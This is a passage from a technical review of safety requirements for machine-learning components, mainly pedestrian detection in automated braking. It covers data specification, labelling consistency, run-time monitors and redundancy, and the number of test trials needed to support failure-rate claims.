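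A partial specification can also be wrong. Salay and Czarnecki suggest conditions based on context, such as that a pedestrian must be within a certain distance of the road. Uber's software contained an assumption of this type, since it did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. A mistaken condition affects every case it covers, so engineers need to validate it as carefully as any other requirement.

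### Human eyesight as a standard

An invariant such as "the same answer in snow" also needs a limit, because no camera can find a pedestrian in a complete white-out. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) use human vision to set this limit in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. If a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the system's.

They first needed a common scale for changes as different as blur and frost. They took an established measure of how much visual information survives a change, called visual information fidelity or VIF, and defined the visual change as

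Δ = 1 − VIF

with Δ set to 0 when people cannot see the change or when it improves the picture. A Δ close to 1 means that little of the original information remains.

About 2,000 people recruited online then looked at photographs for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether each photograph showed a car. The team tested eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, contrast and noise, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each. Five people judged every image, which gave 80,000 answers in the main experiment. For each kind of change, the team found the value of Δ at which people's performance fell by a statistically significant amount.

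People were as accurate on frosted images as on the originals up to a Δ of 0.84. This gives a testable requirement that the system's accuracy on frosted images up to that limit must be no lower than on the originals. A second requirement, for consistency, is that up to a Δ of 0.91 the system must keep its original answer as often as it does when the change is barely noticeable. Testers can check consistency without labelling the images, since they only compare the system's answers.

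Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. Some gaps were small. ResNet-50, for example, was 99.6 per cent accurate on the original photographs and 99.1 per cent on frosted ones. Another model's accuracy fell from 99.5 to 94.1 per cent on a set of much smaller, blurrier pictures. None of the models had trained on the full range of changes that people tolerate, and the team suggests that such training might close the gap. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so the results do not show how current ones would perform.

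The method replaces an arbitrary limit with a measured one, and the thresholds stayed the same when the team recalculated them from random subsets of the images. But the thresholds apply only to similar images. For the small pictures, the accuracy limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61, so a carmaker that changed its camera might have to repeat the experiment. The team also tested only whether a picture contained a car, which is easier than locating a pedestrian in a street.

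The requirement compares a system's performance on altered images with its performance on the originals, so a poor detector can meet it. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier passes with 33 per cent accuracy on both. Human vision is also a low standard for emergency braking, which has to work when the driver has failed to react. A person in dark clothes on an unlit road may be invisible to the driver but detectable by other sensors. The requirement is therefore most useful as a minimum, alongside absolute limits such as those in the table for the pedestrian detector.

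### Components that learn by trial and error

AMLAS was mainly a method for components that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring. Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to specify, so the data stage instead produces plans for training, internal testing and verification. Engineers also cannot easily label a single action as safe, because its effect depends on what follows, so they write requirements for whole sequences of actions. These requirements therefore overlap with those for the complete system.

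The team demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a destination without hitting an obstacle or staying too long in unsafe zones. The developers ran 1,000 trials with objects in random positions. A separate verification plan added 500 random trials and 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' trials | Random verification | Starts near obstacle |
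|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the destination | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements in the random trials but failed two when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the data stage. Without the targeted trials, the team would have accepted the vehicle. With so few trials, the success rates are too close to 60 per cent to show whether the true rates are above or below it, but the increase in time spent in unsafe zones is much larger.

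The example also shows how a requirement can change meaning during testing. The original requirement was that the vehicle must not stay in an unsafe zone for more than 20 steps. The team instead measured the average over all missions, which was 15.9 steps, but the vehicle could still have stayed for well over 20 steps in many of them. A reviewer can find this mistake only because the team wrote down the requirement before choosing the measure.

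### Robustness and retraining

Engineers still do not agree on what robustness means. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found no accepted formal definition in their survey. In the AMLAS guidance, a robust model performs well on inputs that are different from its training data but similar to them, though the guidance does not specify how similar. Paterson and colleagues require the model to stay above a fixed score across listed levels of rain, fog and glare, while Hu and colleagues allow no loss of accuracy within the range that people tolerate.

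Whether a detector passes can depend on whether the requirement sets a fixed limit or is based on human performance. Suppose one detector finds 96 per cent of pedestrians in clear weather and 91 per cent in light fog, while another finds 70 per cent in both. If the fixed limit is 90 per cent, the first detector meets it but fails the human-based requirement, while the second fails the limit but meets the human-based requirement. Developers can avoid the ambiguity by stating each condition, its range and the required result instead of asking for a "robust" model. They still have to decide which conditions to include, and no known method guarantees a complete list.

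Requirements are harder to trace in a neural network than in ordinary braking software. No separate part of the network implements "detect pedestrians from 30 metres", because the same parameters contribute to every detection. An engineer can link the requirement to data, training settings and test results, but not to a particular part of the model.

This matters most when developers retrain the network. Adding night-time images to reduce misses after dark may change parameters that also affect detection by day. Paterson and colleagues note that each trained model is distinct because training involves chance, and D'Amour's team found that models with equal scores can behave differently under changed conditions. A passing result for the old model is therefore weak evidence for the new one. Engineers also cannot use recorded links to choose which tests to repeat, as they can for conventional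 software, so they have no basis for leaving any out.

Reusing an older model makes the link between requirements and behaviour even less direct. In their stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues propose to save time by starting from a network already trained for an autonomous truck. The new detector's behaviour then depends partly on data that another team collected for a different vehicle and different requirements.

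Developers can record the exact version of the requirements, data, training program and model behind each test result. This lets an assessor see which evidence belongs to which model, but it does not show whether old evidence still applies. According to Shahbeigi and Hawkins, AMLAS gives no detailed method for writing clear requirements for learned components, judging their quality or demonstrating their traceability. Their criticism carries extra weight because Hawkins helped create AMLAS.

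## How requirements are placed on data and operating conditions

Testers can check a limit such as "miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians" only on a set of images, and the result depends on which images they use. The choice of training images matters just as much. Many safety engineers therefore treat data as part of the component's specification, alongside a written description of its behaviour, and conclude that developers must specify the data too.

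### Four criteria for data

In the data stage of AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to write requirements under four criteria. For each criterion, the table gives one testable requirement for the pedestrian detector. The distances and the 10 per cent margin match SMIRK's data requirements, and the other figures are invented.

| Criterion | Meaning | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
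| Relevance | The data match the real system's equipment and surroundings | Every image comes from the production camera, mounted 1.2 to 1.4 metres above the road | Compare recording logs with the vehicle design |
| Completeness | The data cover the whole operating domain | The set contains at least 500 pedestrians in each 10-metre band from 10 to 100 metres, both by day and by night | Count the pedestrians in each band |
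| Accuracy | The data and labels record the scene correctly | Each box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would | Remeasure a random sample |
| Balance | The data contain suitable proportions of each class and feature | At least 15 per cent of the pedestrians are children | Count the children |

Vague wording makes data requirements hard to test. Borg and colleagues adapted their completeness requirements from earlier work and replaced the word "sufficient" to make them more specific. Their balance requirements are still vague because they call for enough samples to ensure fairness with respect to gender and age without specifying proportions. Two assessors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same images.

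An accuracy requirement must also specify how annotators label ambiguous cases. If a parked car hides half of a person, an annotator could draw the box around the visible half or around an estimate of the whole body. Hawkins and colleagues suggest recording a pedestrian's position as the point nearest the road.

A dataset can be balanced between classes but not within them. For example, it could have equal numbers of images with and without pedestrians but hardly any images of children. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure that was meant for both sexes but trained on data in which 93.6 per cent of the patients were male.

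Balancing a test set can also make its overall score less realistic. Suppose children are 3 per cent of pedestrians on the road but 15 per cent of those in the test set, and the detector misses 4 per cent of adults and 10 per cent of children. The overall miss rate is 4.9 per cent on the test set but would be about 4.2 per cent on the road. Developers who report the two groups separately avoid this problem and can also see that the detector misses more children than the 7 per cent limit allows.

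SMIRK has 20 data requirements, and its developers used a matrix to link them to the safety requirements for the learned component. The limit on consecutive missed frames has no link in the matrix because Borg and colleagues considered it unrelated to the data requirements. That is questionable, because testing this limit requires video sequences, which a data requirement should specify.

None of the four criteria explicitly covers poisoning, the deliberate corruption of data. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) warns that even carefully selected training data can suffer from it, as well as from bias and omission.

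### From operating domain to coverage table

To check completeness, a team breaks the operating domain down into attributes and divides each attribute into a few values. The pedestrian detector could start with five attributes:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | Overhead sun, low sun, overcast, dusk, night with street lamps, night with headlights only |
| Weather | Dry, light rain, heavy rain, light fog, heavy fog, snow |
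| Distance in metres | 10–20, 20–30, 30–40, 40–50, 50–70, 70–100 |
| Pedestrian | Adult walking, adult running, child, wheelchair user, person pushing a bicycle, person lying in the road |
| Share of body hidden | None, up to 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 per cent |

Five attributes with six values each give 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations. At 100 pedestrians per combination, the team would have to find and label 777,600 pedestrians. A sixth attribute with six values, such as the type of road, would raise the number of combinations to 46,656.

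Even a very narrow domain needs many scenarios. SMIRK's domain has one kind of weather, one kind of light and at most one pedestrian, but its developers simulated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians. They used eight human figures, each in 616 scenarios. Each figure crossed the road in 560 of its scenarios, from either side, at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances from the car, and moved along the road in the other 56.

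A team collecting data on real roads will have little or no data for most combinations. AMLAS permits this if the team identifies the gaps and justifies them. Some combinations hardly ever occur, such as overhead sun in heavy fog. Others are too dangerous to stage, such as Hawkins and colleagues' example of a young child crossing in front of a fast car. The team could simulate that scene, but would then have to show that the differences between the simulation and a real road do not matter for safety.

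The team can choose scenes that cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. The table contains 360 pairs, such as snow with a wheelchair user. Each scene covers ten pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen scenes can include them all. The team could still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a half-hidden child at dusk. Covering every combination of three values would require scenes that include all 2,160 of them.

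Ordinary driving does not fill these gaps well, because difficult conditions seldom coincide. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want verification data to focus on difficult combinations of conditions within the domain. They also want developers to justify how they divide continuous quantities, such as distance, into bands. For example, a band from 50 to 70 metres could look well covered even if every pedestrian in it was closer than 55 metres.

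### Road scenarios and flight parameters

The car industry usually describes operating domains through scenarios. The National Academies committee recommends starting with a catalogue that divides the domain into situations such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto an expressway. Each entry can also specify the weather and whether parked vehicles or cyclists are present. Engineers can easily relate these scenarios to hazards, and testers can stage many of them.

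Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) start from the data in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. They define an operational design domain by measurable parameters, each with a permitted range and, where relevant, a distribution. The parameters cover the aircraft's surroundings, its motion and the health of its equipment.

One example is a component for use during take-off, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too little data on take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the neural network to altitudes of zero or more and leave lower altitudes to the surrounding software. Testers can also use the ranges to identify edge cases, where one parameter is at its limit, and corner cases, where several are, such as Mach 0.4 at sea level.

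A specified range can still be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed a limit of Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the developers must either exclude these aircraft or extend the range.

The pedestrian detector's operating domain would be harder to define with numbers alone. Brightness and distance can be specified as ranges, but the difference between a walking adult and a person pushing a bicycle cannot. A team working on road vehicles probably needs scenarios to specify what must appear in the images, and parameters to specify how much the light, distance and blur must vary.

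In draft guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define one operating domain for the whole system and a more detailed one for the learned component. Developers must trace the component domain's parameters to any corresponding parameters in the system's domain. EASA uses the term "operational design domain" (ODD) only for the component's domain, whereas carmakers use it for the whole vehicle's. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA does not specify how to write either domain. They propose a table format for both and applied it to a collision-avoidance system, producing a more detailed component domain than earlier ones for the same task.

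### How much data, and who collects it

A coverage table specifies the variety of the data but not the amount. The National Academies committee concluded in Finding 3-4 that designers need to specify both the quantity of training data and the ways in which the data must vary. It added that engineers need new tools for this.

To estimate the quantity, designers train the component on small amounts of data and plot its accuracy as the amount grows. This learning curve often follows a simple law, which they can extend to larger amounts. In one common form, the error rate e after training on n images is

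e(n) = a × n^(−b)

where a and b are constants that the designers fit to their results. Suppose a detector misses 16 per cent of pedestrians after training on 10,000 images and 8 per cent after 100,000. The miss rate halves with each tenfold increase, so b is about 0.3. The detector should reach the 7 per cent limit at about 156,000 images, but would need a million to reach 4 per cent. The team can compare the cost of the extra images with the cost of handling more misses elsewhere in the system.

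A single learning curve describes only average performance on one mixture of images. The committee wants designers to set data requirements for each scenario and each learned component, with lower error rates where mistakes do more harm. Curves also flatten when the remaining errors come from sensor noise or wrong labels, and more images of the same kind then help little.

The committee's proposal for separate teams applies to the data requirements as well as to the images. The verification team should write its own data requirements for each learned component, and a separate data team should collect the data. If one team wrote the requirements for both training and verification and forgot wheelchair users, wheelchair users would be missing from the training images and from the test that should have revealed the mistake. The committee also suggests having several teams write requirements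 independently, because close agreement is a sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement is weaker evidence if the teams worked from the same scenario catalogue, since they could all repeat its omissions.

Hawkins and colleagues add that developers should not see the verification data, because they could otherwise find a model that handles the images in it but fails on similar ones.

SMIRK's developers used different human figures in each of their three data sets. They trained the detector on three adult figures and kept the only child figure for verification. The verification results therefore indicate how well the detector recognises people unlike those it was trained on. But the split left the development data without any children, although SMIRK's operating domain includes them.

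### How consistent labels are

Developers treat labels as ground truth, but people do not always give the same item the same label twice. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) attributes some of this inconsistency to concept evolution, in which a person's idea of a category changes.

*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) describes a study in which nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, the experts gave a page the same label 81.7 per cent of the time. For six of the nine, the changes leaned significantly in one direction, which suggests that their idea of the category had shifted and the changes were not just random slips.

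Random slips alone would have to be frequent to produce this much disagreement. With two possible labels and an independent chance e of a wrong one in each session, the two labels agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e²

This equals 0.817 when e is about 0.10, so about one label in ten would be wrong in each session. Web pages are probably harder to classify than pedestrians, and nine people are a small sample, so the figure does not apply directly to road images. But annotators of road images also face doubtful cases, such as a reflection in a shop window or a distant shape in the dark.

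Even a few label errors can make a dangerous detector appear safe. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, but annotators overlook 50 standing in deep shadow. The detector misses 40 of those 50 and another 40 of the 950 labelled pedestrians. Its measured miss rate is 4.2 per cent, well within the limit, but its true miss rate is 8 per cent. Label errors bias the measured rate downwards because annotators often overlook the same people that a camera-based detector is most likely to miss.

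Teams can reduce the problem by giving annotators better tools and more time to resolve disagreements. Kulesza and colleagues tested a tool that lets people sort doubtful examples into named groups and move whole groups later. People using it revised more labels and were more consistent. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which three specialists first labelled images by majority vote and then settled disagreements by discussion. Using the labels agreed after discussion reduced the same model's errors by 30 per cent. A data requirement can therefore specify how annotators must resolve disagreements, as well as how precisely they must draw boxes.

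Annotators can be consistent and still all make the same mistake. If they all follow an instruction to ignore people on scooters, their labels will agree perfectly, and the detector may learn to ignore these people too.

### How industry writes data requirements

Interviews suggest that few companies write data requirements this precisely. *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components* (Malleswaran and Dinakaran, 2022) reports interviews with ten specialists, including developers, a requirements engineer, a functional safety manager and two academic researchers with industry experience. The interviews used automatic emergency braking as an example. *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same interviews further.

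Six of the ten participants said that requirements for data variety were missing or that criteria for completeness were unclear. One had worked with an instruction to collect data "under varying weather conditions" without knowing what that meant. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Four reported lacking guidelines for selecting data, and Heyn and colleagues found that teams often relied on undocumented habits. A coverage table could specify a minimum count for each condition, such as darkness, but someone would still have to justify the count.

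Five interviewees found little help in the safety standards their companies used. One said ISO 26262 gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but prescribes only a process for software. Heyn and colleagues point to newer standards for AI, including ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, so the interviews may not reflect current practice. The sample was also small and came mostly from the car industry.

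Three interviewees said that an unclear operating domain made it difficult to specify training data. Shahbeigi and Hawkins also report that automotive engineers struggle to decide how much detail a domain description needs. Some teams instead let the available data determine the domain. SMIRK's developers, for example, took their list of pedestrian types from the simulator's catalogue, in which every child is a boy and every road worker is a man. A set of images made from that catalogue will include every type on the list, so the completeness check cannot detect that girls are missing.

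### Completeness in an open world

Developers need an independent reference to judge whether a dataset is complete. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found only one published method that provides one, by Barzamini and Rahimi. It uses language processing to help collect a domain's concepts and their variations, then checks which of them appear in the dataset. Developers could use it to discover that a pedestrian dataset contains no wheelchair users, but they would miss any kind of road user that is also absent from the reference.

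Public roads are an open world, where new things appear even within the operating domain. A team that drew up its coverage table before electric scooters became common could have filled every cell without an image of someone riding one. Kaakai and colleagues use the term novelty for data that lie within every stated range but would fall outside the domain if its description included another parameter. For example, a domain defined by light, weather and distance would include images taken through a cracked lens, because no parameter describes the lens's condition.

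Nobody can check before release that the data vary in every way that matters, so the National Academies committee wants developers to keep looking for new situations while the component is in use, collect data on them and retrain the component. The data requirements must also change. If the team adds scooter riders as a seventh type of pedestrian, the coverage table gains 1,296 combinations, and the team must again decide which to cover and justify leaving out the rest.

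## The view that safety should rest on the surrounding system

If no data specification can be complete before release, engineers can try to build a vehicle that stays safe even when its learned component is wrong or behaves unexpectedly. Simpler parts that engineers can verify by conventional methods limit what the learned component can do, so nobody has to trust it. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) makes this case for aircraft.

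The approach depends on safety being easier to check than the task is to perform. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assumes that flying a planned route is far more complex than predicting whether the aircraft will be safe for the next short period. A component that only makes this prediction can be small enough to specify and check thoroughly. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, add that engineers can sometimes argue that conventional software may contain no faults. They think a learned model is unlikely to be fault-free because its failures are too easy to find.

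### A run-time monitor with a fallback

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the usual design, the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, such as a neural network, proposes an action. A monitor checks for an imminent breach of a safety limit, while a backup controller continuously computes a safe alternative. If the monitor detects an imminent breach, a switch transfers control to the backup. In Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

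Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, applied the idea to taxiing. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and the aircraft steers by that estimate. Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional means:

- One adds up velocity measurements from GPS.
- One finds the painted line with ordinary edge detection, and also corrects the GPS position.
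- One adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors, for use when the other two are unavailable.

A selector continually chooses the monitor with the most reliable estimate. Another program then orders the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. A further monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, which helps the aircraft resume after an intervention. The team generated the selector and the command program from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct. The team tested the design at four in the afternoon with a network trained only on morning images. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

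*SafetyNet* (2021) tested a similar design for cars in simulation. A neural network plans the car's path, and a rule-based layer checks it. The layer substitutes a fallback path if the planned one would leave the drivable surface, touch an obstacle, meet the predicted path of another road user or require impossibly abrupt steering. Adding the layer reduced collisions by 95 per cent and close calls by 40 per cent, but the car drove too passively 29.5 per cent more often. The layer can only check the path against road users the car has detected, so these results do not show that it would protect a pedestrian whom the detector missed.

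### Redundant sensors and cautious driving

A second or third sensor can protect against missed pedestrians. Mobileye, which makes driver assistance systems, gives the example of a car that decides whether to brake by majority vote. If the camera and radar agree, the car follows them, and if they disagree, it follows the lidar (a laser scanner). Many decisions have more than two options, such as where the lane runs, so three systems could give three different answers. Mobileye therefore has a "guardian" check the primary system's answer, and the car uses a fallback system's answer if the guardian rejects it.

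The mathematical case for redundancy is strong if the channels fail independently. If each of three channels is wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

If p is one in 100,000, this is about three in ten billion. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses this reasoning to reduce the test data needed for an error rate of one in a billion from about 10⁹ examples to about 10⁵ for each channel.

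A vehicle can also adjust its driving to allow for uncertainty. The National Academies committee gives the example of a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may let the camera recognise the object. At night it could also turn up its headlights. If the object is unfamiliar and looks as if it could move, the car should keep well away from it. Uber's car in Tempe did not slow down in this way.

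Slowing down also makes the detector's task easier. At 50 km/h on a dry road, the pedestrian detector needed a range of 30 metres. At 30 km/h the same calculation gives about 15 metres. A simple rule for when to slow down is

p × H > S

where p is the probability that the object is a person in the car's path, H is the harm of hitting them and S is the cost of slowing down for nothing. If H is 10,000 times S, the car should slow whenever p is above one in 10,000. The rule only works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 1 per cent of the objects given a 1 per cent chance of being a person really are people. A network that is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar object will not trigger the rule.

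### When there is no safe state

A fallback works only if the system has a safe action available. When the monitor in an emergency braking system flags the camera's output as unreliable, the software can ignore the camera and risk hitting a pedestrian, or brake and risk stopping for an obstacle that isn't there (ghost braking). Ignoring the camera is usually tolerable because a driver is still in control and the car is no less safe than one without the system, but a driverless car has no driver to fall back on.

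Stopping can also be dangerous. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of driving models, warns that emergency braking that triggers too often can lead to rear-end collisions. A monitor that is too strict can leave the car stuck in traffic, and one that is too lenient gives little protection. The survey therefore recommends that researchers report what triggers their safety layers, how often they intervene and how they affect the car's progress.

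A taxiing aircraft can stop, but on an active runway it may block another aircraft, so Cofer's design tries to avoid unnecessary stops. An aircraft on approach cannot stop. It can go around, climbing away to try again, but this takes fuel and clear airspace, and may have to be decided within seconds of touchdown. Cofer lists the choice between landing and going around as a further problem for the method.

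### Monitors that are learned too

Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because GPS measures the same distance that the network estimates, but no simple instrument can detect whether an object is a pedestrian. A radar can confirm that something is there, but a car that braked for every radar echo would also brake for harmless objects such as metal drain covers. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) accepts that a monitor simpler than the main system can detect only some of its errors.

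Engineers therefore often use machine learning for the monitors as well. A novelty detector raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. It compares the network's internal representation of the new input with its representations of familiar ones. As the National Academies committee explains, a network learns to represent only the features that its training task requires. If every pedestrian in the training images was upright, the network may not represent posture, and the detector may not flag a person lying in the road.

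*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) found this kind of failure in a simulated taxiing aircraft. A learned failure detector slowed the aircraft whenever it predicted that the camera-based controller would fail, which reduced failures by 42 per cent. But the detector was poor at predicting failures caused by yellow lines on one runway, because neither its training data nor the controller's included runways with yellow lines.

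A domain-exit detector checks whether the vehicle is still within its operating domain. GPS can show that the car has left the motorway, but the detector may need a camera and a learned component to recognise fog. To train the detector, developers need examples of every way the car could leave the domain. They must also choose a threshold that catches nearly every exit without too many false alarms. At ten frames a second, a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per frame would produce 36 false alarms an hour.

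The committee found that retraining for an open world starts with detecting novelties (Finding 3-3), and that novelty and domain-exit detectors depend particularly on assumptions that nobody can check before release (Finding 3-7). Developers can hold back some known novelties for testing, but they cannot know whether these resemble the ones the vehicle will encounter.

A learned monitor therefore needs its own safety and data requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) derives such requirements for a module that detects whether a car is inside its permitted area. That area is easier to define than a pedestrian, so relying on a monitor can still reduce the problem.

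### Channels that fail together

The calculation for three channels assumed independent failures. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption for conventional software. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a version of the same missile-defence program without communicating, then ran every version on a million random inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independence would predict. Most of the shared failures came from a few kinds of mistake, especially in geometric calculations.

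*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Two or more of the 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. All the agents worked from the same specification, and many of these failures came from its difficult or ambiguous parts.

Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. The remaining groups averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average would have been less than one failure per group.

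Neural networks can share failures too. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of image classifiers with different data, designs and starting values. Even the most different networks had a correlation of about 0.60 between their errors. If two channels each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability

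p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two pedestrian detectors each miss 7 per cent of frames, both miss the same frame 0.5 per cent of the time when their misses are independent, but 4.4 per cent of the time when the correlation between their misses is 0.60. When the miss rate p is very small, the probability that both miss is close to ρp, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.60, the second detector therefore catches only about 40 per cent of the first one's misses, however accurate both become.

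These networks classified small pictures and handwritten characters. Using different views of the same object to stand in for different sensors reduced the correlation more, but not enough to gain the full benefit of independence. A camera and a radar differ much more than two views do, so their errors may be less correlated. Radar works in the dark and copes well with bad weather, but fog and rain can degrade the camera and lidar together. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues also list timing mismatches between sensors in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). These mismatches can corrupt the combined data even when each sensor works. They note that methods for combining sensors can hide a fault without identifying which sensor has it.

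*The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several monitoring designs in simulated traffic. When an object was missing from the first channel only, a car without a monitor always crashed, and none of the monitored cars did. When both channels had the same weakness, collisions increased in the designs that relied on the second channel.

Aviation regulators give the surrounding system limited credit. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that EASA does not lower the assurance level of a learned component merely because it is part of a larger system. EASA will initially reject learned components at the two most critical levels. The FAA also made no such reduction when it assessed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots.

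### End-to-end driving models

The designs described so far rely on separate components whose outputs other parts can check. An end-to-end driving model instead learns to turn sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Tesla replaced its older code with this kind of architecture, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

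*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes monolithic models, which are a single network, from modular models, which have separate parts for tasks such as perception and planning but are trained as a whole. Testers can still examine the perception part of a modular model, although a correct detection does not guarantee a safe action. A monolithic model may have no output that reports pedestrians, so the requirements have to apply to the vehicle's behaviour. The table shows how some of the pedestrian detector's requirements would change, with invented figures for the vehicle.

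| Requirement for the detector | Requirement for the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Detect pedestrians from 30 m | From 50 km/h on a dry road, stop before reaching a pedestrian who is visible from 30 m |
| Miss a pedestrian in at most 7 per cent of frames | No direct equivalent |
| Estimate distance to within 2 m | Stop at least 1 m short of the pedestrian |
| Report an absent pedestrian in at most 0.1 per cent of frames | Brake hard without cause at most once in 100,000 km |

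Requirements of this kind are closer to what matters, and they would have covered Uber's failures in path prediction and braking. But testing them takes more runs, because a four-second approach gives forty frames for checking a detector and only one result for the vehicle. The cause of a failure is also harder to identify.

Kou and colleagues start from six hazards of a motorway driving function, including failing to keep a safe distance and leaving the operating domain. They trace each hazard back to causes in the model's parts and its development, such as road scenes missing from the training data. Their case study uses a modular model, and much of this internal analysis would be impossible for a monolithic one.

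*When and How Severely* (2026) sets limits on the camera noise that a driving model can tolerate, based on how much the noise changes the planned path. A single limit for all driving was unnecessarily strict in four of six scenarios, so the paper sets a separate limit for each. It also limits how often the path may change severely, because two disturbances with the same average error can carry different risks.

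*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's guidance on AI safety, assumes that engineers have already divided the vehicle's acceptable risk into measurable targets for the AI component. The paper argues that engineers have not yet done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over.

Some companies put a separate safety layer around an end-to-end model. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, describes a production Mercedes-Benz that runs an end-to-end model alongside a conventional safety system, but gives no figures for how often the safety system intervenes. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, rejects purely end-to-end driving because engineers cannot easily see how such a model reaches its decisions. In its cars, a separate AI-based layer checks every path that the driving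 software proposes. A safety layer must detect a pedestrian to reject a path that would hit them, so the requirements for a pedestrian detector also apply to the safety layer.

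## Whether testing can show that the requirements are met

A requirement such as "miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians" is only useful if someone can show that the detector meets it. For large neural networks, most of the evidence has to come from tests, and engineers disagree about how much testing can show. The National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. Waymo's driverless taxis have driven more than 270 million miles with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Both findings can be true because the committee is concerned with rare events and consistent performance, while Waymo's figures are averages.

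### How many trials a failure rate requires

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is below 5 per cent, a tester who has seen no failures can rule out that value of p with 95 per cent confidence. The borderline case is

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

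because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Equivalently, n trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

To show that emergency braking fails in at most 1 per cent of approaches, a team therefore needs 300 approaches without a failure. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 approaches. The same rule applies to hours of operation, so a limit of one failure in a billion hours requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). They would have to drive day and night for some 85 years to accumulate those hours.

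A test that allows no failures will also reject many good systems. A braking system that fails in 0.3 per cent of approaches easily meets the 1 per cent limit, but has only a 41 per cent chance of completing 300 approaches without a failure. Testers can instead run more trials and allow a few failures. Up to five failures in 1,050 approaches still support the 1 per cent limit, and this system would pass that test about 90 per cent of the time.

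### Where the assumptions break down

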